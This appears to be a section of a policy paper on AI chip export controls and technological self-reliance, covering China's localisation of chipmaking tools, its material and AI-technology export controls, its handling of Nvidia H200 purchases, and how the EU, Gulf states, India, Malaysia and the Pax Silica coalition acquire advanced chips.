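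Some differences in legal power also depend partly on how governments interpret their laws and what they believe chips are for. The United States restricted its citizens' work in advanced Chinese chip factories by deciding that such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. Japan and South Korea have powers over services connected with those weapons, but they do not consider chip production to be connected with them. They might have gained a similar control by reading their laws more broadly, if their courts and lawyers had accepted it.

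Governments can also change the law to give themselves powers they lack. Wolf (2023) urged the American government to help allied legislatures do this, and South Korea's parliament amended its trade law the following year. In Taiwan, the push comes more directly from the United States. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the economics ministry plans to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement between the two governments.

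## China: self-reliance as a doctrine and as a response to denial

China planned to make its own chips and chipmaking machines long before October 2022, but its chipmakers kept buying foreign machines until they feared losing access to them. Even so, the effects of doctrine and denial are hard to separate, because earlier embargoes helped form the doctrine.

### Chip plans before 2018

Self-reliance was already a slogan under Mao Zedong, whose government had good reasons to adopt it. For part of the 1950s the Western allies embargoed China more strictly than the Soviet Union, and in 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its technical advisers. President Xi Jinping links self-reliance to "national rejuvenation", which means recovering the standing that the Communist Party says China lost to foreign powers in the nineteenth century. If this doctrine drives policy, China would have sought its own chip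 industry whatever the United States did.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* makes the best case for this view. A 2006 national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a technical roadmap for "Made in China 2025" added deadlines in September 2015. Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre processes before 2020 and 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes before 2025. They were also to build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before 2030.

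The doctrine therefore passes the hoop test, but China had never had free access to the best technology. A 2002 American policy review explicitly aimed to keep advanced chipmaking equipment for trusted allies and sell China older machines. The Commerce Department banned Intel's sales to Chinese supercomputer centres only months before the 2015 roadmap.

Solar power is a cleaner comparison because the United States put no export controls on the machines that make silicon solar cells. China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines, so Beijing evidently promotes domestic production even when nobody threatens to cut off its supply. But solar panels also became a large export business, so ordinary industrial ambition could explain that policy as well as a belief in autonomy could.

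### ZTE, Huawei and the chipmakers' change of mind

In April 2018 the United States forbade its companies to supply ZTE, and within weeks ZTE had stopped most of its operations. Chinese leaders treated the ban as a turning point, according to CSIS, and the central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said the ban had shown that China's advanced mobile payments meant little without phones, chips and operating systems. The restrictions on Huawei followed in 2019 and 2020.

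The memory maker YMTC, for example, began a campaign in 2019 to remove American products from its supply chain. The campaign was full-time work for more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC yet, but it was responding to what had happened to other companies. The United States added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022.

YMTC's campaign counts against a purely doctrinal explanation. If the plans of 2006 and 2015 had been enough, a state-backed company founded in 2016 should have favoured Chinese machines from the beginning. Instead, it bought foreign ones and turned to Chinese ones when relying on foreign suppliers became risky. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the company now wants Chinese tools to make up 70 percent of its equipment but still needs foreign ones for its most advanced memory.

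Chen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *U.S. Export Control Policies on China's Semiconductor Industry*, a master's thesis from Taiwan that uses power transition theory, which studies how dissatisfied rising states challenge leading ones. Chen argues that American pressure slowed China's progress in advanced chips but made it more determined to do without foreign suppliers.

### Spending and localisation before and after October 2022

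The table compares the rounds of the Big Fund, China's main state chip fund, with Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment spending by chip factories in China. The equipment figures come from the research firm MIR, as reported in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (2026), a Chinese article on Japanese toolmakers' falling sales.

| Measure | Before October 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, capital raised | 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |
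| Chinese share, equipment for making chips on the wafer | 10% (2021) | 21% (2025) |
| Chinese share, etching | 10% (2021) | 37% (2025) |
| Chinese share, cleaning | 23% (2021) | 30% (2025) |
| Chinese share, packaging and testing | 19% (2021) | 36% (2025) |

Chinese toolmakers gained a tenth of the market for wafer equipment during fifteen years of official plans, then doubled that share in the next four years. This is the best statistical evidence that denial mattered. The Big Fund's record is less clear, because the state was already increasing its spending before the broad controls. Each round was larger than the last, by 47 percent in 2019 and 69 percent in 2024.

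Starting in 2021 also hides the effect of the ZTE and Huawei cases, because Chinese companies had by then had three years to react. CSIS found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast from 2015 onwards and somewhat more slowly after 2021. One possible reason is that the 2022 controls took away the American parts and engineers these companies relied on. Denial can thus make domestic machines harder to build even as it increases the desire for them. Another possible reason is that Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines and so temporarily needed fewer Chinese ones.

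If denial were the main cause, Chinese companies should have gained most in the machines they could no longer buy. They gained a great deal in etching, but lithography, where foreign controls are strictest, remains one of China's weakest areas (Tavenner 2026, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*). Technical difficulty seems to limit progress more than motivation does. In the packaging row, the Chinese share nearly doubled even though American controls concentrate on earlier stages, which suggests a general preference for Chinese suppliers. That comparison is fragile, though, because Tavenner also finds that China lost some market share in 2025 in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools.

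Chinese chip factories have recently been replacing foreign tools faster. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese machines made up about 35 percent of the equipment installed at factories in China in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The 35 percent figure is higher than MIR's because it counts installed tools rather than spending. Sales to China by the five largest Japanese toolmakers fell 12 percent in the year to March 2026, their first decline, although the Chinese market hardly shrank. Much of what these companies sell there is still legal, so Chinese factories may be replacing machines they are still allowed to buy. Earlier stockpiling may also explain some of the fall.

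This growth has not been very profitable. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but that their gross margins mostly did not improve.

CSIS concludes that no change in American policy could now persuade China to stop replacing foreign equipment. That fits both explanations, because a committed believer in autonomy would continue, and so would a pragmatic official who had watched Washington cut off ZTE, Huawei and then the whole country.

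### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China also controls materials that foreign chipmakers and other manufacturers need. Its main restrictions closely followed American or allied measures.

| American or allied measure | Chinese response | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: Dutch rule on immersion lithography published | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium announced | 3 |
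| 2 December 2024: wider American chip controls | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 1 |
| 2 April 2025: American tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | 2 |
| 29 September 2025: American affiliates rule made public | 9 October 2025: rare-earth controls that reach foreign-made goods | 10 |

China's October 2025 package of rules had six announcements, and a regulation adopted a year earlier supplied the legal basis for the most far-reaching one. Beijing could hardly have written these rules in a few days. Foreign measures explain when China used its powers, but China had already prepared those powers.

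The choice of materials fits Farrell and Newman's theory well. China refines nearly all of the world's gallium, so other countries cannot quickly replace its supply. In 2025 China also restricted the export of gallium extraction technology, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reported. This makes it harder for foreign refiners to develop an alternative supply.

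The October 2025 rules went further than any earlier Chinese control. A manufacturer outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to send a product to a third country if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value. The same applied to certain goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* adds that the rules covered companies at least half owned by listed organisations, and that licences for military users would be refused by default.

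Officials would have reviewed applications involving advanced chips case by case. They defined advanced chips as logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory with 256 or more layers, a definition similar to the American one of 2022. China also put TechInsights, the firm that had found a TSMC component in Huawei's AI chip, on its list of unreliable entities.

### The October 2026 draft on AI technology

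On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the list includes models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad. Technology already published in open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies.

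*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that the draft restricts a model's core technology if developers used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. Three Chinese models meet the parameter threshold: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The first two have open versions that would be exempt. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the controls would apply to it.

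A few technologies would face an outright ban, including models trained on the most sensitive state data and software that generates and alters malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover certain AI agents that serve national defence and core government work. 荣 points out that AI chips and computing clusters appear only among the restricted technologies.

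A dispute over a Chinese start-up is a likely trigger for the draft. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The registration rule covers this kind of case because it applies when a foreigner takes control of a technology's Chinese owner. The draft did not respond to a particular American measure. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) notes that it came soon after Xi's visit to the United States, where the two countries had agreed to lower some tariffs and begin talks on AI.

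Officials had considered a stricter policy. In July, according to OODAloop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, they consulted companies about keeping advanced technology and leading start-ups out of Western hands and limiting foreign downloads of model weights. The draft instead promises nearly automatic licences for open-source releases. Chinese developers have won many foreign users with cheap models, so a ban on downloads would have hurt them. Commercial interest, rather than a doctrine of self-reliance, explains why Beijing would let companies give away so much technology that the doctrine could justify keeping at home.

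### Whether copying American law shows a norm spreading

China has borrowed heavily from American export control law. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, suggests that American rules inspired the clause on foreign-made goods in China's 2024 regulation. Unlike the American rules, the Chinese clause leaves the decision to the commerce ministry, which "may" require a licence for such goods. That discretion is useful to a government that wants to threaten a control before deciding whether to impose it.

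A constructivist could argue that China is learning what responsible powers do. Its export controls date from the 1990s, when it was joining agreements against the spread of weapons. In 2026 the commerce ministry said it was following "international common practice" and targeting no particular country, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Dutch and Japanese ministers had used similarly neutral language in 2023.

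The rare-earth rules fit this interpretation badly. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) explains that the ministry presented the October 2025 package partly as a response to the affiliates rule, and Cui's *Chinese Top Trade Expert* places the two measures in the same sequence. China suspended its new rules a month later when Washington suspended its own. If officials had adopted the rules because they felt obliged to keep rare earths from foreign armies, they should have been much less willing to trade the rules away. Beijing had also spent years condemning American claims over foreign companies as "long-arm jurisdiction", but it used the same practice because it worked.

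China is nevertheless making the practice more normal. In 2026 it put 14 EU organisations on its export control list, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*. As more governments claim powers over foreign companies and goods, each will find it harder to call the others' claims illegitimate, even if they all acted from self-interest.

The AI draft is better evidence that China imitated American controls without an immediate use for them as a weapon. Like the draft, the American AI Diffusion Rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for model weights and exempted openly released models, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes. Washington never enforced that rule, so China was not retaliating against an American control in force. The Chinese drafters may simply have wanted a familiar number. Experts quoted by Global Times give a more general reason for China's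 controls, that the country used to import most of its advanced technology and now exports some too. That is a material explanation for starting to control technology a country once had little of.

### Nvidia chips that Beijing discouraged companies from buying

Beijing's resistance to Nvidia is the hardest test of the doctrine, because Chinese AI companies wanted the chips and Washington was willing to sell them. The resistance began in July 2025, when the internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and remote shut-off features in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Howard Lutnick's remarks about making Chinese developers dependent on American technology had insulted senior Chinese officials. Officials then discouraged purchases of the H20, and in September they told large companies to stop buying a newer Nvidia chip,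 the RTX Pro 6000D.

The same newspaper reported that regulators had by then concluded that Chinese processors matched the chips Nvidia could sell in China. If the regulators were right, China gave up little with the September decision. The H200 is a better test because, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Chinese chips have yet to match its capabilities.

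In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month Beijing told leading AI companies that it would allow some purchases. Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026).

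The first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington was understood to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each approved company, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) notes that this restriction leaves many of them idle because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them.

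This was the position in early November 2026:

| Chip | Reported quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | About 10,000 at each of several large internet companies | On the mainland with approval |
| H200 | Small, unspecified quantities | Bought through intermediaries |
| H200 | About 600,000 | In Hong Kong, awaiting import approval |
| RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip | More than 3 million | Ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |

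Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments by mid-November, so the number of H200s probably changed little by December. The RTX orders have a list value of more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a chip, but they may not all be delivered. If Beijing lets in all the chips, China will become more dependent on Nvidia in one part of the market while limiting that dependence in another.

The restrictions have been expensive for buyers. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. Several motives could explain why Beijing accepted that cost.

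Fear of another American ban explains China's policy better than fear of sabotage. A government convinced that the H200 contained a hidden off switch would be unlikely to let its leading AI companies train models on it. Security fears still have some basis, since the Chip Security Act would require tracking and Washington has changed its mind more than once about what Nvidia may sell.

The aim of protecting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers explains more of the details. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model) but allowed limited H200 purchases for training, where domestic chips are weaker. This protects a young industry while still giving its customers some access to foreign chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described the approvals as a temporary way to relieve a training bottleneck.

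China has been pressing Washington for high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that its chipmakers cannot produce enough AI chips. That weakens this explanation, because a company that already sells everything it makes gains few immediate sales when a competitor leaves. The larger benefit comes later, if Chinese developers write their software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Beijing would then be giving up computing power today for independence later. Lutnick wanted to sell chips because he thought developers would become dependent on them, and Chinese officials had reason to refuse if they believed the same.

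**Bargaining** is the least convincing motive. Beijing could have withheld approval to get something it wanted more, such as high-bandwidth memory. But it began approving purchases in July without an obvious American concession, and it kept most of the chips in Hong Kong after Xi's visit and after both governments extended their truce.

**The ideational explanation** is that officials value autonomy for its own sake and regard dependence on American chips as humiliating. The reaction to Lutnick supports this, but it is known only from anonymous accounts. Officials' beliefs about AI could also make losing computing power seem less serious. Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, said Chinese policymakers see several AI races rather than a single race to human-level intelligence. An official who cares mainly about efficient models and practical applications will worry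 less about lacking H200s than one who believes, as some Biden officials did, that compute will decide the contest. However, Chinese developers may have turned to efficiency because they were short of chips.

China's political system makes such a policy easier to carry out. Bradford and colleagues argue that its top-down control of companies favours state-led investment, whereas American institutions favour export controls issued by the executive. The same control lets Chinese officials steer private purchases through meetings and informal instructions, as they did with Nvidia's chips. An American president would find it much harder to stop technology companies from buying the best available chip this way.

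Officials permitted H200s where Chinese chips fell short, which counts against an unconditional commitment to self-reliance. But they also restricted purchases that China's largest AI companies were ready to make, giving up computing power, which counts against a simple commercial explanation. A belief that dependence is dangerous fits both facts, though by 2026 officials could have learned it just as easily from what happened to ZTE and Huawei as from party doctrine. The best evidence of officials' priorities would be the companies' applications for H200s and the replies they received. Refusals mainly in cases where a Huawei chip could do the job would indicate that officials were managing an industry, while refusals even where no Chinese chip could do it would indicate that they valued autonomy more than the models those companies wanted to train.

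## States that mainly buy advanced chips: the European Union, the Gulf, India and Malaysia

These governments cannot withhold advanced chips from others, but they must decide how many to acquire and what to give up for them. Each can have only as much computing power as it can pay for, supply with electricity and get American permission to import. India's tightest limit is public money. The Gulf states have money and energy but need American licences. The European Union (EU) is short of public funds and cheap electricity. Malaysia mostly hosts chips owned by foreign companies, so it depends on the US government trusting it to keep track of them.

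Many of these governments describe their aim as "sovereign AI", meaning national control over the data centres, data and models a country relies on. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted the phrase in Dubai in February 2024, and by August 2025 the company expected more than $20 billion that year from sovereign AI projects. Because the main seller helped to spread the phrase, these governments' use of it is weak evidence that they share a belief.

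### The European Union and digital sovereignty

The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production from 10 to 20 percent by 2030. Its first recital describes semiconductors as essential to the Union's economy and security. The act therefore subsidises factories, as an industrial policy would, but also lets the Commission monitor supplies and buy chips jointly in a crisis. In the same year, the Commission proposed changes to the EU's cybersecurity certificates under a treaty article on industrial competitiveness. Some legal scholars call this approach "regulatory mercantilism". The EU tries to bring important technology onto its own territory and, where it cannot, extends its rules abroad.

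When a law treats market share as a security goal, one cannot tell from its stated purpose whether officials were thinking about threats or industry. Its results are easier to judge. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors published the Commission's own forecast of an 11.7 percent market share in 2030.

The Commission responded by proposing a second act, Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June, in a package that also includes a Cloud and AI Development Act (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). Chandler (2026), in *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*, reports that the latter aims to triple European data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The sums are €120 billion for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centres, but most of this is a target for money the EU hopes to attract,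 according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026).

Sovereignty language may help to explain why a policy survives results like these. In *The paradox of semiconductors* (Institute of International Relations Prague, 2024), Linda Monsees argues that this language legitimises subsidies to large global corporations and makes them hard to challenge politically. The subsidies also have beneficiaries who would defend them however they were justified. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argues that Europe should try to become indispensable to others instead of self-sufficient, which was also the idea behind Japan's economic security strategy.

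Europe's public computing sites depend on American chips. The existing "AI factories" are hubs built around the supercomputers of the EU's joint computing body (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories*). On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories" (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). It hopes to raise over €10 billion from public budgets and €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion of this was committed when bidding opened, and the gigafactories will also use American chips (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026).

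The Commission originally planned to put about 100,000 advanced processors at each site. Thirty billion euros across seven sites would be roughly €43,000 per processor, including the buildings and the power supply. Since the best Nvidia chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, a large part of the money Europe budgeted for technological sovereignty would go to Nvidia, a Californian company.

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) had already set out the EU's intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The statement was part of a trade agreement that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. The EU also planned to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". Bermingham (2025), in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*,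 reads this security clause as aimed at China. CEPA notes that Washington promised in return only to "endeavor to facilitate" exports, and that the EU could not easily spend $40 billion by 2028 without bigger budgets or counting its members' own purchases. The tariff deal is enough to explain why the EU made the pledge.

It doesn't explain why the EU also wants to depend less on the United States, which protects it. In the European Commission's announcement of the June package, President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe could not rely on outsiders for the technology behind its hospitals, power grids and other services. Farrell and Newman's theory offers a material reason, since an ally's control of a hub is dangerous if the ally might use it. For example, that same month the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its latest models, according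 to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The Commission must have drafted most of its package before then, so the order can only have confirmed an existing fear.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips sent to the Gulf in 2023, partly because it feared that China would get them. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had the most to lose. It used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security commitments that the US and UAE governments had discussed.

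During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The licences came much more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each company's allowance was 7 percent of the reported annual figure for the UAE. Releasing chips in small batches lets Washington check how the buyers behave before it approves more.

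Saudi officials were just as willing to choose between the United States and China. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state fund for electronics manufacturing, told Bloomberg that it would divest from China if Washington asked. Humain was founded a year later and ordered 18,000 Nvidia chips almost at once. When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, the two governments signed an AI partnership and a defence agreement, and he raised Saudi Arabia's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion.

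An earlier dispute suggests that the UAE gives up Chinese ties when it gains enough in return. In 2021 Washington wanted the UAE to remove Huawei from its mobile networks before receiving F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended the talks, citing costs and "sovereign operational restrictions". The American alliance and the Chinese supplier were the same in both cases. But replacing a national phone network is far more expensive than replacing one company's servers, and the UAE could buy French jets, while nobody else sold chips as good as Nvidia's. Interests explain both decisions, even if the UAE's view of China and itself never changed.

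Self-image may still explain why the UAE's plans are so ambitious. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) describes the country as a "trusted global partner", a phrase that also suits a government waiting for licences. In February 2026 G42 announced an assurance framework designed to meet American supply-chain requirements, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The plans survived the war with Iran, which stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026. The National reports that in March the State Department's Jacob Helberg said current events had made work with the UAE on AI even more meaningful.

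### India's shared computing pool

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years. The government pays part of the cost when start-ups, universities and public bodies rent processors from private data centres. By late 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 processors at an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. It also gave Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s to build a model for Indian languages.

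This is a small programme for a country of 1.4 billion people, providing about 26 processors per million inhabitants, many of them older models. One licence for G42 in November 2025 amounted to about 3,200 processors per million inhabitants of the UAE. Foreign companies are also spending far more in India than the state is. In October 2025 Google announced a plan for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam worth $15 billion, twelve times the mission's budget.

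The cabinet gave "tech sovereignty" as one reason for the mission when announcing it. In India, that idea is much older than AI. Governments since independence have tried to avoid depending on any one great power, first calling this non-alignment and more recently "strategic autonomy". In the late 1980s, after the United States refused to sell India a powerful Cray supercomputer because it feared military use, the Indian government founded a computing centre that built its own machine by 1991. The belief easily passes the hoop test, although an earlier refusal to sell the country technology helped to form it, as in China.

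Strategic autonomy predicts a public programme better than it predicts India's diplomacy. India joined Pax Silica, an American technology coalition, on 20 February 2026, although a government that wanted to keep its distance from Washington might have stayed out. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, considers the move surprisingly quick. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treats it as a sign that India and the United States were repairing relations after a turbulent year in which Trump had imposed 50 percent tariffs on many Indian goods. Indian officials can reply that autonomy means joining many groups and obeying none. But if autonomy is compatible with either joining or staying out, it cannot explain why India joined.

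### Malaysia's permits

Malaysia assembles and tests about 13 percent of the world's chips, and its southern state of Johor has become one of Asia's largest data-centre sites. Chinese companies are important customers there. Malaysia also promotes its neutrality to attract chip companies. In May 2024 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim offered them the country as the "most neutral and non-aligned location" for production.

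American suspicion threatened the business. In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving about $390 million. The servers in the case went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. In March Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. On 4 July Bloomberg reported that American officials had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

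Ten days later Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country needed a permit and had to give at least 30 days' notice. It used a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 and said it was considering whether to add the chips to its regular control list. The ministry said Malaysia would not tolerate attempts to get round export controls.

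The sequence and the wording both point to American pressure. A government worried about what AI chips can do would have little reason to limit the rule to chips of American origin. The permit also protected Malaysia's main interest because it applied to chips leaving the country, so Chinese companies could keep renting chips that stayed in Johor.

The United States closed that route itself with its remote-access rule of November 2026. American officials were not convinced that Malaysia's permits had brought the risk under control. The rule's exception for American-owned buyers favours American data-centre companies over Malaysian ones.

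Malaysia has little room to stay neutral between American and Chinese chips. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system running on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them due by 2026. She withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation. The week before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules.

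### Pax Silica: shared values or useful partners

Pax Silica is an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. Its membership lets us compare what governments say they share with what they can offer one another. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the official text from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists seven signatories on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some early accounts, including NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, also listed the Netherlands and the UAE, which attended but signed later.

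Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India joined in February. Ten more countries signed at a second summit on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records the EU's signature on the same day. The Commission argued that the declaration would contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty", three weeks after using the same term for a package meant to reduce foreign dependence. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories to the declaration by August and 35 to a separate statement on AI opportunity.

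Members promise to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology, but the declaration is not binding. The United States announced only $50 million in aid in June, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). One project, Pax Pass, would speed up trusted shipments of AI goods through Panama. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean sees few tangible results so far, though he thinks the shipping data could help enforce export controls.

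Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) calls the participants "like-minded countries", but they are not all democracies, since Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan are members. The Pax Silica declaration mentions trust, shared interests and fair markets but neither democracy nor human rights. The contest between democracies and autocracies that Biden's officials emphasised has disappeared from this part of American policy.

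Partners' usefulness explains membership better than their values do. Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which Washington draws on each partner's comparative advantage, such as minerals, money, factories or ports. Kazakhstan has minerals, the UAE has capital and energy, and the Netherlands has ASML. But almost any country has something to contribute, so the explanation must also rule some countries out. Under either explanation, Canada should have been one of the first members, because it is a democratic ally with minerals and cheap electricity. It attended the first summit as a guest, but Bean lists it and Mexico among the important countries left out. Both were in trade disputes with the Trump administration, which is a more likely reason than a lack of shared values or minerals.

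Malaysia is another awkward case because its packaging plants would be useful. In June, The National named 21 of the 24 members, and neither Malaysia nor Saudi Arabia was among them.

A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which commits its signatories to a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and proposes five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The signatories were the original seven, Qatar, the UAE and India, and Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that they had China in mind. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands did not sign, in the same month that the Dutch were fighting the MATCH Act. Washington may simply have invited the early members, since the signing took place at a "founders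 retreat" and all ten signatories had joined by February. The absences are therefore not clear evidence of a European protest. Europe's divisions make it easier to leave out, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power.

### What money and alliances leave unexplained

The incomes in the table are rounded World Bank figures for 2024. The last column summarises how governments describe themselves.

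| Buyer | Income per person | Energy | Security ties | Trade with China | Stated self-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $43,000 | Imports fuel; electricity costs industry far more than in the United States | Most members in NATO | Very large, with a deficit of about €300 billion | A sovereign power that makes its own choices |
| UAE | $50,000 | Oil, gas, solar and nuclear | Hosts American forces | Large; China is a leading partner | Trusted partner and AI pioneer |
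| Saudi Arabia | $35,000 | Oil, gas and solar | Defence agreement with Washington | China is its largest partner | A future AI hub with an economy beyond oil |
| India | $2,700 | Mostly coal; imports oil | No alliance; buys Russian and Western arms | Large imports, few exports | Autonomous power and voice of poorer countries |
| Malaysia | $12,000 | Exports gas; data centres strain supplies in Johor | No alliance with Washington | China is its largest partner | Neutral and non-aligned |

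Money and energy explain most of the difference in scale, including the gap between India's rented pool and Abu Dhabi's campus. They also explain Europe's reliance on private investors. Kuwait has oil wealth and American bases but no comparable project, which fits the pattern because it had power cuts in 2024 and 2025.

Security ties explain less than one might expect. The AI Diffusion Rule put only ten of the EU's 27 members in its top tier, so NATO membership did not bring equal treatment. The UAE has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but it secured a data-centre campus larger than any in Europe by offering money, electricity and looser ties with China. The effect of trade with China depends mainly on what a country sells. The Gulf lost little by breaking with Huawei, because its oil has other buyers and Washington has not asked it to stop exporting oil to China. Malaysia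 had more to lose, because part of its business was renting computing power to Chinese companies.

Saudi Arabia's apparent absence from Pax Silica is harder to explain, because the country resembles the UAE on every material measure and received a licence of the same size on the same day. It may have seen no need to join after signing its own AI partnership with Washington, or it may be keeping more distance from a coalition aimed at its largest customer. Its public statements don't show which explanation is correct.

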